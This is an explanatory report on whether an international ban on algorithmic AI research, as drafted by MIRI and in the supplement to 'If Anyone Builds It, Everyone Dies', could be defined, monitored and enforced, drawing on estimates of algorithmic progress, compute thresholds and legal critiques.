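# Can a ban on algorithmic AI research be monitored and enforced?

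## What would be banned, and why are limits on chips not thought enough?

Artificial superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that would far outperform humans at every cognitive task. Some researchers want governments to ban building one until the risks are under control. Their plans start with computer chips, because training a leading AI model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips that inspectors can find and count. The most detailed plans come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California. They would also restrict algorithmic research, meaning work on methods that let an AI system reach a given ability with less computation, or a higher ability with the same computation. Under such a ban, a scientist could break the law by publishing certain papers or running certain experiments, even on a computer they may legally own.

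### What AI ability depends on

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three inputs that drive progress in such models: computation, data and algorithms. Researchers measure computation as training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. Data means the text, images and artificially generated examples that the model learns from, and both quantity and quality matter. Algorithms are the methods that use computation and data to produce a capable model.

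Mixture-of-experts is an example of an algorithmic improvement. An ordinary network uses all of its parameters to process each token (a word or piece of a word). A mixture-of-experts network has separate blocks of parameters and uses only a few of the blocks for each token. The Chinese model Qwen3-30B-A3B has roughly 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion for each token, so it needs about a tenth of the arithmetic per token that an ordinary network of that size would need. The same chips can therefore process more tokens.

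Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), explains how the field measures this. If a new method reaches the same level of ability with a tenth of the training compute, its efficiency gain is 10×, and a developer who adopts it in effect has ten times as many chips. "Effective compute" is the efficiency gain multiplied by the actual training compute. Algorithmic progress is the yearly rate of gain. At 3× a year, reaching a given level of ability will take a third as much training compute next year as it does now. The usual figures include gains from better data, so Ho prefers the term "software progress".

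### The proposals

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. An online supplement to the book, *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, sketches the measures that a worldwide halt would need. To limit algorithmic progress, it relies mainly on criminal law. If it were "illegal to publish certain AI research", or to perform certain experiments, the supplement expects that almost all potential AI researchers would stay away, since most people do not want to break the law when the consequences are real. Governments could also use export controls to require a licence for sharing or publishing covered work. The supplement's examples of algorithmic progress are mixture-of-experts, FlashAttention (a way of carrying out standard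 operations that makes better use of the chip's design) and GRPO (a method for fine-tuning a model after its main training). All three reached the field through openly published papers, so the restrictions would target the normal output of AI research. The supplement describes its suggestions as first drafts that should not be treated as authoritative.

MIRI's Technical Governance Team has written out a full draft treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China, which would form an Executive Council with a veto for each. A technical body under the Council would inspect sites, approve training runs and keep the rules up to date. The numerical limits are these:

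| Activity | Level | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training a model | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Training a model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Holding AI chips together | Above 16 H100-equivalents | Only at a monitored site |

An H100-equivalent is computing hardware as fast as one Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip that performs about 10^15 operations a second. Sixteen of them cost around $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, work on the same job or share fast enough connections, so an owner could not avoid the limit by spreading a cluster over several rooms.

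These thresholds are well below the amount of compute developers already use to train models. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4×10^24 FLOP, four times the prohibited level, and according to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025. Scher and colleagues deliberately chose low thresholds because, they argue, nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. People could still use existing models, because the agreement permits inference (running a trained model).

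The treaty would also restrict research. Some of the restricted research would be controlled, meaning scientists could do it under supervision, and the rest would be banned. The restrictions would include methods that sharply cut the computation needed for general-purpose systems, and work that makes the treaty harder to verify. Research on narrow applications, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, would remain unrestricted. Anyone training a model with more than 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques from an approved list, and an unfamiliar technique in such a run would be treated as a sign that somebody had done forbidden research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist today.

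### Why restrict research as well as chips?

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They argue for doing it anyway because AI can advance through better algorithms as well as more computation, so limiting only computation would leave the other source of progress. If training compute grows 5× a year and algorithmic progress runs at 3×, effective compute grows 15× a year. If training compute stopped growing, effective compute would still grow 3× a year, about two-fifths of the old pace measured in doublings. With algorithmic progress of 10× a year, nearly three-fifths of the pace would remain. This assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate without growing compute, which there are reasons to doubt, but it explains why Scher and colleagues regard a treaty limited to chips as a slowdown and not a halt.

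Scher and colleagues break the danger into three parts. One is steady progress, which they call the fast grind. If algorithms become 3× more efficient each year, the size of cluster that inspectors must watch to give the same assurance shrinks by a factor of three each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example at the same rate, in which a training run that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need only about 1,000 two years later. Hardware also gets cheaper, with the computation that a dollar buys growing about 1.3× a year. If these trends continue long enough, ordinary home computers become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

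Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computation needed for a given result by 7.2×, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. That equals about two years of ordinary progress. Such jumps are a problem mainly because they come without warning. A treaty body can plan to lower its thresholds if they erode by 3× a year, but it can't plan for an unexpected method that makes, say, fine-tuning far more powerful than the rules assumed.

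Finally, someone might find a way to build AI without deep learning. Scher and colleagues think such an approach would probably need far less computation than today's methods, and if it worked, a treaty based on counting chips would fail. This is the most speculative of their worries, and its timing can't be predicted from trends.

Peter Barnett, also of MIRI, reaches a similar view for governments that only want to keep the option of stopping later. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists continued algorithmic progress among the developments that are almost impossible to reverse, because widely known methods stay known. He concludes that governments would probably need some limits on research if they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months. Conversely, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that many past improvements saved more in larger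 training runs, and takes this as moderate evidence that a limit on algorithms would fail without a limit on compute. This is consistent with the MIRI plans, which never offered research restrictions as a substitute for chip controls.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

Much turns on the rate, and the published estimates are far apart. Barnett gives the range as 3× to 60× a year.

The low figure comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which compared 231 language models by size, date and how well they predicted text. It covers 2012 to 2023 and only pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The central estimate was 3×, and with updated data the 95% interval runs from 1.5× to 64×.

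In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tried to measure ability more directly. They combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale that gives each model an ability C and each test a difficulty. They related ability to training compute F by the formula C = k·log(F) + b, where k is how much ability rises with log(F) and b is the part of ability not explained by compute. They interpreted b as algorithmic quality. Its yearly rise was equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 6, with results for different model families between 2× and 50×. A weak point is the estimate of k, which is based on only twelve models, all from Meta's Llama series.

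The high figure comes from Aaron Scher, the lead author of the draft treaty. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how quickly the training compute needed to reach a given score on a composite test fell. A weighted average over a series of scores gives nearly 60× a year, and the median gives 16×. The estimates for individual scores vary widely, from about 2× to about 30,000×. One critic objected that two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had produced the result. Scher reran the numbers without them and got 44× for the average and still 16× for the median, and the critic withdrew the claim. The median looks safer. Scher's overall guess is 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

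Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher measures catch-up, which is how quickly others can match an existing level of ability with less computing power. Catch-up is fast partly because followers can train on the leader's outputs (distillation). Progress at the frontier, where there is no stronger model to copy, may be slower. Catch-up is the relevant rate for a treaty if the worry is that a model like today's best will soon fit on a small cluster, but the frontier rate is the better guide if the worry is a superintelligence that nobody has yet built, since there is nothing to distil from. The 3× figure also leaves out post-training, the stage after pretraining in which developers teach a model to reason or follow instructions. A good deal of recent improvement has come from this stage.

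Hans Gundlach and colleagues argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that much of the measured algorithmic progress reflects growing compute rather than a stream of new ideas. They trained transformers and the older LSTM networks side by side. As Ho reports the results, the transformer's advantage was 6.3× at 10^15 FLOP and 26× at 3×10^16, and extending the trend to 10^23 gives more than 20,000×. So the benefit of a single old invention grows as training runs get larger. They estimate progress at the 10^23 scale at only 2.23× a year. The extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, and the trend may not hold that far. A related analysis, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, gets about 1.6× a year when data and model size are held fixed.

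Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, split the gain differently. They trained small models using every pairing of one year's model recipe with one year's public dataset, from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 over the period, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together that is about 44×, or 1.9× a year, though they warn that data quality probably matters less for large models than for the small ones they tested. A research ban aimed only at network designs might therefore miss the larger source of progress. The MIRI draft also covers data, counting its selection and generation among the methods used to create frontier models.

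After reading most of this literature, Ho's best guess is 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, and he says his guess might change from day to day. That uncertainty is fair, because the evidence supports "several times a year" well but doesn't support any single number.

Newer data suggest that pretraining progress sped up in 2026, but they do not settle the rate. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written with Tom Cunningham at the evaluation group METR, fitted a trend to these data in which loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast.

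Loss falls both when developers find better methods and when they use more chips. The curve does not separate the two, so it does not show a sevenfold jump in algorithmic progress. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes the result to OpenAI fixing a problem that had stopped it from scaling up pretraining for two years, then applying two years of stored-up research at once and training on much more hardware. Tenobrus of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, puts more weight on efficiency and sees it as a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that the loss figures also leave out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code.

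### Five hundred years on sixteen chips

To see how these rates would affect the MIRI limits, suppose someone owns sixteen H100s, the most the draft treaty allows outside a monitored site, and secretly uses them for training. Each chip can perform 989 trillion operations a second. A training run might use 40% of that in practice, so the cluster would perform about 6.3×10^15 operations a second, or 2×10^23 in a year.

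Suppose that training a dangerous model with today's methods would take 10^26 FLOP. This figure is illustrative, since nobody knows the true one. The sixteen chips would need 500 years to train the model, so the chip limit would look very safe.

Algorithmic progress divides the time the job takes by g each year, so the job takes 500/g^t years if it starts t years from now. That time falls to one year when g^t reaches 500, at t = ln(500)/ln(g).

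| Algorithmic progress (g) | Years until a one-year run suffices |
|---|---|
| 1.6× a year | 13.2 |
| 2.23× a year | 7.7 |
| 3× a year | 5.7 |
| 10× a year | 2.7 |
| 60× a year | 1.5 |

The answer depends much more on g than on the starting figure. If the dangerous model needed 10^27 FLOP instead, the owner would have to wait another 2.1 years with g at 3×, or one more year with g at 10×. Cutting the chip limit tenfold, to fewer than two H100s, would add only the same amount of time. According to MIRI's summary, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. On that basis, a single home computer could train the model after nine or ten years at 3×, or four or five years at 10×.

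The historical rates come from a period of rapidly growing compute. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, progress would be slower in a world with frozen chips, even without a research ban, so the upper rows of the table may be closer to the truth. But the 60× row describes catch-up with existing models, which anyone could still learn from under the treaty. On any row except perhaps the first, a chip limit fixed today would stop being effective well before the end of the intended decades-long halt.

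### The objection

Critics answer that a ban on research could not work, even if the arithmetic supports one. They argue that ideas are invisible, take few resources to develop, and have already spread widely.

Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* responded to the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. It argued that violations would be "nearly impossible to detect" unless a whistleblower came forward, and that the government would have to rely on companies and universities to certify their own good behaviour. That pause would have applied to large training runs, which at least need buildings, power lines and cooling. A better training method could be even harder to detect, because it may exist only in a researcher's head and a few files. MIRI accepts much of this argument. Its summary says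 that software is considerably harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, and gives that as the reason for controlling hardware first.

The Brookings commentary argues that the uranium and centrifuges needed for nuclear weapons are hard to get and handle and have few other uses, whereas data and computing power are easy to get and have many lawful uses. Scher and colleagues can reply that frontier training takes thousands of data-centre chips, which are expensive and hard to hide. That reply is weaker for research, because the treaty would leave sixteen H100s unmonitored, about as many as a well-funded university laboratory owns. The two sides disagree on the factual question of how much researchers can discover with so little hardware.

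According to the commentary, the government probably could not even list the companies and universities to question, and an American moratorium would have no force abroad. The proposers themselves are unsure how many people have the knowledge to improve AI algorithms. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* puts the number in the hundreds or low thousands, but allows that a conservative estimate could be much higher, given that the world has tens of millions of software engineers. Barnett adds that researchers can move to a country that refuses to let inspectors interview them.

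## Can forbidden research be told apart from ordinary computer science?

Under a research ban, a scientist would need to know before starting an experiment whether it was legal, and an inspector would need to reach the same answer. Both would consult Article VIII of the draft treaty, which exists in two versions. One is in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Scher and colleagues wrote the other for their later agreement. The versions share much of their wording but differ greatly in how much computer science they cover.

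### Two versions of Article VIII

| Subject | Book's draft | MIRI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Better training methods | Any gain in ability, or in the efficiency of AI "development, deployment, or use" | Gains that "significantly" raise ability towards superintelligence or "dramatically" cut the computation needed |
| Training spread over many sites | All such methods, and training methods suited to consumer hardware | Methods that would let developers build superintelligence outside monitored sites or evade the training limits |
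| AI other than machine learning | All research | Research that would materially advance towards superintelligence or undermine verification |
| AI chips | Better designs and manufacturing methods | The same |
| Specific applications, such as medical diagnosis | No exemption | Exempt, unless they advance general abilities |

Article VIII of the book's draft sets no minimum size for an improvement, so it would cover a change that made training 1% cheaper. It applies to the "methods used to create frontier models", which Article II defines to include network architectures, training algorithms and work on data. The definition excludes methods that do not change a trained model's parameters, such as better prompts.

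The clause on other kinds of AI is very broad, because the draft defines AI as a computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning. Taken literally, the clause would restrict research on chess programs and route planners that use no machine learning. Scher and colleagues use the same definition, but concede that it may be too broad and would like to refine it to clearly exclude spellcheckers and image recognition.

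The text of the agreement is much narrower. Its scope depends heavily on the words "materially", "significantly" and "dramatically", and the draft gives no number for any of them.

However, the commentary that Scher and colleagues publish alongside the text is broader than the text. It extends the ban to anything that might make AI systems cheaper to train or more capable, however small the gain. The text covers only research that would do so, and it takes the size of the gain into account. The commentary also includes inference algorithms, while the text covers only training methods. The commentary is more cautious than the text only about other kinds of AI, such as brain-inspired AI and genetic algorithms, which it treats as fields the treaty body might restrict later if they seem likely to lead to superintelligence.

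The gap probably exists because of steady progress, which Scher and colleagues list among their main worries. Ten methods that each save 10% of the computation would together cut it to about 35% of the original, though none is dramatic on its own. An official who followed the agreement's text would probably have to allow all ten, while one who followed the commentary would restrict them all and end up close to the book's draft.

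### Who decides what is banned

Both drafts set up a Research Controls division inside the treaty's technical body to sort all restricted research into controlled and banned. Governments would monitor controlled research and make it available to the division for review. Neither draft gives a criterion for the sorting. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) doesn't give one either, and treats the question of which research to ban as outside its scope. Officials would therefore have to decide where controlled research ends and banned research begins, which is the line that matters most to scientists.

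The division could also change the definition of restricted research, and researchers could ask it for rulings. Scher and colleagues compare the division to the US agency that decides day to day which nuclear information is secret. If a delay would pose a security risk, the head of the technical body could change the definition immediately, but the change would need the Executive Council's approval to last longer than thirty days. In the book's draft, the council has fifteen members and decides by majority if it cannot reach consensus. In the agreement, the United States and China are at first the only members, and either could veto extending an emergency restriction or removing an outdated one.

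Both versions also forbid governments to "assist, encourage, or share" banned research. The forms of help they list are funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing, providing controlled tools or chips, and facilitating collaboration. Scher and colleagues made the list long to cover projects that cross borders, such as a company in one country hiring someone in a second to operate chips in a third. These duties apply to governments, which would have to pass their own laws to bind individuals.

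Some of the listed acts are unclear. Hosting could mean giving a researcher a desk or storing their code on a server. Teaching raises a harder problem, because neither draft exempts knowledge from before a set date. A lecture on the transformer, which dates from 2017, would presumably be legal, since the article restricts improvements. A lecture on an improvement discovered after the treaty came into force would probably be illegal, even if every student could find it online.

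### Five test cases

In a 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher acknowledged that benign AI activity is hard to distinguish from dangerous activity. The hypothetical cases below show how hard it would be under each version.

**A faster attention routine.** Attention is the step in a transformer that determines how much each token draws on the others. Suppose a programmer rewrites the code so that the chip spends less time moving data, while the results stay mathematically identical. FlashAttention was an improvement of this kind. The book's draft restricts the new routine because it makes both development and use more efficient.

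Under the agreement, the answer depends on what "computational resources" means, because the routine shortens the time training takes without reducing the number of operations. If it raised the share of a chip's speed that training can use from 40% to 60%, an owner of sixteen H100s could finish three years' work in two. That speedup equals about four and a half months of algorithmic progress at 3× a year. Few people would call it dramatic, but an official worried about hidden clusters might still want to prevent it.

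An optimiser is the rule for how far to change each parameter at each training step. The book's draft names optimisers in its definitions, so it restricts any better one. Under the agreement, an official would have to estimate how much computation a new optimiser saves in a frontier training run, and a small test can't settle that. Scher cites industry practitioners who report that many ideas work in small experiments but scale poorly, while other methods save more as training runs grow. A test at frontier scale would exceed 10^24 FLOP, which the treaty prohibits. It is also unclear how the agreement would treat an optimiser invented for weather forecasting and never tried on a language model.

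Engineers can compress a trained model so that it runs on cheaper hardware, for instance by storing each parameter with fewer digits. This changes the parameters and makes the model more efficient to run, so the book's draft probably restricts it. A defence lawyer could argue that compressing a model is not a way of creating one.

The agreement covers training methods, so rounding off the parameters of a finished model seems to be legal. But it also restricts research that would undermine verification, and a compressed model could run on a cluster too small for inspectors to monitor. Distillation is a form of training and falls more clearly within both versions if the gain is large enough.

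A method developed for medical imaging can become useful in other kinds of AI. In 2015, researchers in Freiburg published U-Net, a network design for outlining structures in biomedical images. It later became a standard part of image generators such as Stable Diffusion.

The book's draft has no exemption for medical research, but when U-Net was published, nobody could have shown that it improved the methods used to create frontier models. The agreement permits and encourages such work as long as it does not advance general abilities. Neither version covers what happens to a published paper if its method turns out to be useful elsewhere. Both would have governments set up secure channels for reporting and containing accidental discoveries, but these help only if the researcher notices the wider use before publishing. Scher proposes that organisations doing controlled research register their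 plans in advance, but concedes that the later effects of research are inherently hard to predict.

Some safety research also makes models more capable. Safety researchers did much of the early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the answers they prefer. The method also made chatbots far more useful. The book's draft would restrict a new method of this kind because it improves a model's capabilities, and the agreement would restrict it if the improvement were significant.

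Neither version of Article VIII exempts safety research. Both drafts allow exceptions for safety evaluations, but these apply to the limits on training runs. This is awkward for Scher and colleagues, who want the halt to last until researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems, or problems in getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. If officials banned every safety method that also made AI more capable, they would delay the end of the halt. Neither draft guarantees that such methods would be controlled instead, which seems the natural solution.

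### Drawing the line by purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, faces a similar problem, because many poisons have ordinary uses. Factories make plastics from phosgene, which armies used as a weapon in the First World War. The convention therefore defines chemical weapons by their purpose rather than by a list of substances. The definition published by the OPCW, which oversees the convention, includes every toxic chemical "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", so it also covers chemicals that nobody has yet invented. Even when the purpose is permitted, the types and quantities must be consistent with it. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine and research, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not depend on toxicity, and law enforcement.

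A test of researchers' purpose would work well for some AI research. *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* (tsvibt, 2024) points out that courts already judge states of mind. A killing is murder only if the killer intended it and did not reasonably believe their life was in danger. A court could similarly decide whether a group had set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans across all cognitive tasks.

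Most people who improve AI algorithms, however, only want a cheaper or better product, and they can make progress towards superintelligence without intending to. Scher and colleagues discuss an international ban on lasers "specifically designed" to blind people, and find such wording too weak for their purpose because it would not stop someone from creating superintelligence by accident. Under their agreement, if someone develops AI without authorisation and in breach of the training limits, the treaty body assumes that they are aiming at superintelligence.

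Chemical inspectors can also use quantity as evidence of purpose. A laboratory that tests gas masks can account for a few grams of nerve agent, but not for several tonnes. Quantity can't reveal the purpose of an algorithm, because a covert project would need only one copy of the code. Code that a company writes to lower its electricity bill could serve such a project equally well. Inspectors could partly rely on the amount of computing power instead, since a hospital that books enough chips for a frontier training run ought to be able to explain why. That would not help with experiments small enough to run on a few unmonitored chips.

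Even for chemicals, states have disagreed about which purposes are permitted. *Biological and Chemical Security After COVID-19* called for national moratoria on weapons using chemicals that act on the central nervous system until the OPCW had decided whether police could use them under the law-enforcement exemption. In December 2021, 24 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, its members voted that spraying such chemicals as an aerosol is not consistent with law enforcement.

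### Method, measured result or approved list

The book's draft mostly defines forbidden research by its methods. An official can usually see from a paper whether it concerns a network architecture or an optimiser, without guessing at the author's motives. But the same methods are used throughout machine learning, including in applications that nobody wants to stop. A list of methods also has gaps. Scher and colleagues warn that a ban on machine learning alone might encourage researchers to invent something that falls outside the definition. The book's draft therefore covers every other kind of AI too, which makes it very broad.

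A narrow rule spares more science but gives inspectors more difficult judgements to make. Scher notes that if the rules prohibited all new training, software that monitors chips would only have to distinguish training from inference. He expects most realistic definitions to be harder to enforce with such software.

A numerical limit on results would look more precise but be hard to apply. Suppose the treaty banned any method that cuts the training compute needed for a fixed test score by more than 20%. Researchers would learn that they had crossed the limit only after making the discovery. The measured saving would also depend on the test and the size of the training run. And a group could divide a 40% saving into three legal steps of about 16% each. A simpler rule would ban any method that other people could apply to an unrelated field with good results. That would cover the transformer,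 but also much of statistics and numerical computing.

The agreement has a list of approved techniques, which has no equivalent in the book's draft. Before a training run of more than 10^22 FLOP could begin, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to check the code for unlisted techniques and approve the run in writing. This puts the burden on the developer, and officials don't have to foresee every dangerous invention. But the list restricts only the techniques used in medium-sized training runs, not what people study, and much research would stay well below the threshold, which sixteen H100s can reach in about a week. Permitted projects above the threshold couldn't use a harmless new technique until the treaty body had added it to the list. Somebody would also have to decide when a variation on a listed technique becomes a new one.

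The approved list seems the most workable of these for large training runs, because inspectors would have the code to examine. For papers and small experiments, a broad list of methods with exceptions that officials grant on request would be clearer than the agreement's current text, but it would also put much more ordinary computer science under supervision.

### The legal objection

Katalina, a corporate lawyer with experience at technology companies, argues in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (2025) that many proposals define what they forbid by its result, as anything that could lead to human extinction. She says such a rule can't take effect before the harm, and nobody would be left to enforce it afterward. She wants lawmakers to prohibit specific earlier steps and to hold developers liable whatever their intentions. She cites limits from nuclear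 and missile control as models, such as 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, or a missile that carries 500 kg over 300 km.

She also rejects tsvibt's comparison with ordinary crimes, arguing that society can survive a court's mistake about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter. She expects an AI ban to follow the European Union's AI Act, which mainly threatens companies with fines and does not stop them from developing a prohibited system internally. Company lawyers would look for gaps, as they do with tax law. She estimates that multinationals get away with perhaps 80% of what tax law was meant to prevent.

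One commenter replied that most AGI bans they had seen set limits on training compute or chips, and Katalina agreed that her original claim was probably too broad. The MIRI drafts do define superintelligence by outcome, as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but they set numerical limits on training. Her objection applies more strongly to the agreement's Article VIII, under which an official must judge whether research would "materially advance" towards that outcome, than to the book's draft, under which any gain in efficiency is enough for research to be banned. Her suggested thresholds, such as an AI system's ability to copy itself or to deceive people systematically, would not help much here because they describe finished systems, not research papers.

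Other commenters doubted that precision was the right aim. One preferred to start with a definition that is too broad and narrow it as knowledge improves, because waiting for an accurate one could take too long. Katalina had cited the former US ban on assault weapons, with its list of models and ten-round limit on magazines, as an example of clear drafting. Another commenter answered that the ban classified guns largely by appearance and left more powerful hunting rifles legal, so its precision did little to reduce gun violence.

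Another proposal was to treat every system as AGI unless its developer could show that it was incapable, for instance because it had learned only from protein structures. A critic compared this to calling everything a nuclear weapon unless it verifiably contained no nuclear material, which would include a glass of tap water. Someone replied that simple facts rule out most objects, since nothing made of paper or built to a 1925 design is a nuclear weapon. Another participant pointed out that the comparison fails in one respect, because physicists can measure a critical mass but nobody knows the equivalent for AI.

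Harold, a lawyer working in Tokyo, gave the most practical reply. He said Japan's tax authority deliberately leaves some boundaries vague and penalises companies that obey the letter of the law but break its spirit. It publishes answers to companies' questions, but does not consider itself bound by them if a company exploits a loophole in bad faith. Katalina objected that companies would move their most dangerous projects abroad, and Harold answered that every global treaty has this problem.

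Like that tax authority, the Research Controls division would answer researchers' questions and could redraw the boundary when someone found a gap. But the Japanese system depends on a single professional body that companies take seriously and that can enforce its decisions. Under the MIRI agreement, the United States and China could each veto the division's rulings, and each would have its own companies to protect.

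## Does algorithmic research need enough computing power to be noticed?

A research ban would be much easier to enforce if every useful discovery took thousands of chips, because inspectors would only need to watch large data centres. But if researchers can make discoveries on a few machines in an ordinary office, chip monitoring would miss this work, and governments would have to monitor people instead.

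### Thirty-six innovations

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, made the first attempt to measure how much computing power algorithmic research needs. He listed 36 pretraining improvements used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese DeepSeek-V3, and in three earlier models on which they build. For each improvement, he estimated the total number of operations used to train all the models for the paper that introduced it. Where he could, he also recorded the hardware capacity, meaning how many operations per second the researchers' chips could perform together.

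The two measures can differ a great deal. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations. Most of these reorganise a calculation without changing its result, so researchers can check them with a few training steps instead of training a whole model. But some of those checks need many chips at once. ZeRO, a method for dividing training memory among chips, took almost no computation to test but required hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

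The table gives some of Barnett's figures. The last column shows how long sixteen H100s would take to perform the same number of operations, if training uses 40% of their speed.

| Innovation | Operations (FLOP) | Hardware (H100-equivalents) | Time on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 4×10^19 | 0.09 | 2 hours |
| ZeRO (2019) | Negligible | 51 | Needs more chips |
| FlashAttention (2022) | 6×10^20 | 2.6 | 1 day |
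| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022) | 1×10^23 | Unknown | 6 months |
| DeepSeekMoE (2024) | 1.2×10^23 | Unknown | 7 months |
| Multi-token prediction (2024) | 3.9×10^23 | Unknown | 23 months |

Barnett then found that researchers could have developed about half of the innovations under a cap of eight H100s. The share was also about half under a cap on total operations equal to the number OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019. He concluded that caps on computing power are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically unless governments combine them with other measures, such as laws.

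The MIRI agreement would leave clusters of up to sixteen H100-equivalents unmonitored, twice the size of Barnett's cap. His data include the hardware for only 23 of the 36 innovations. Of those, 13 fit within eight H100s and 15 within sixteen. Two more exceeded sixteen by less than half a chip. The other six used between 50 and 485 H100-equivalents, and all six are ways of dividing training among many chips, which a small secret project would have less use for. Most of the innovations without hardware figures are recent and took a lot of computation. Even if none of them could have fit within sixteen, 15 of the 36 innovations (42%) did, so roughly half fall within the agreement's unmonitored range.

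The operation counts support the same conclusion. For 24 of the 36, all the experiments in the original paper combined used less than 10^22 FLOP, the lowest level at which the agreement requires approval for a single training run.

The result strengthens MIRI's argument for restricting research, because limits on chips would leave much of that research unaffected. But it also means that inspectors could not enforce the restriction by counting chips.

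### Are the requirements growing?

Recent innovations took more computing power than older ones. Barnett found that, excluding innovations that needed a negligible amount, operations per innovation grew 2.5× a year (95% interval 1.9× to 3.4×). Hardware capacity grew 2.1× a year. Chip performance per dollar improves by only 1.3× a year, so cheaper chips can't explain the whole increase. If the trends continued to 2028, innovations that need substantial computation would take a median of 10^24 FLOP, and the median innovation would take about 1,000 H100s. Inspectors would have a much better chance of finding a cluster that large.

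However, the projection is probably a poor guide to research under a ban. Teams that had more hardware also used more operations, so some of the growth may just reflect how much hardware was available. Researchers with few chips would run smaller experiments and stop the unpromising ones earlier. They might also turn to ideas that take little computing power to test.

The data have other gaps. Papers report the experiments that worked, so the totals leave out failed attempts and the earlier work on which each idea depends. Barnett also counted only the first paper on each idea, though other teams often had to test the idea again at a larger scale before developers trusted it. These omissions make the totals too low. But the totals may also overstate the computation required, because they measure what researchers used rather than what they needed. The list also covers only pretraining and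 only open models. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic may have made unpublished discoveries that took far more computation.

### Which improvements need scale?

Barnett counted innovations without measuring how much each one helped. If the half that needed less computing power were minor refinements, a secret laboratory with sixteen chips would not be a great threat.

Gundlach and colleagues changed one component of a small transformer at a time, such as the optimiser or the way the model keeps track of word order, and measured how much computation the model then needed to reach the same accuracy at predicting text. Most changes cut the computation needed by less than half. All the changes together, including the switch from the older LSTM design, cut it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7. Because improvements overlap, combining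 the gains claimed in individual papers exaggerates progress.

They then trained three families of models at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters: a modern transformer, a transformer without four of the improvements made since 2017, and an LSTM. The two transformers improved with computation at nearly the same rate. The newer one was better by a roughly constant factor, so these improvements help a small laboratory about as much as a large one. The transformer's lead over the LSTM, however, grew with computation.

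A second change that depends on scale is in how developers divide a training budget between a bigger model and more text. They had been following a rule from 2020 that allocated too little to text. The Chinchilla study corrected it in 2022, and the error would have wasted more and more computing power as budgets rose. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this correction mathematically and did not test it in new experiments.

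Extrapolated to a typical notable model of 2023, at about 1.3×10^22 FLOP, the gains since 2012 come to 3,360×:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the total, in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7× | 16% |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6× | 12% |

The two changes that depend on scale therefore account for 88%. For models trained with only 10^16 FLOP, the total gain over the decade might be just 20×, less than the improvement in hardware over the same time.

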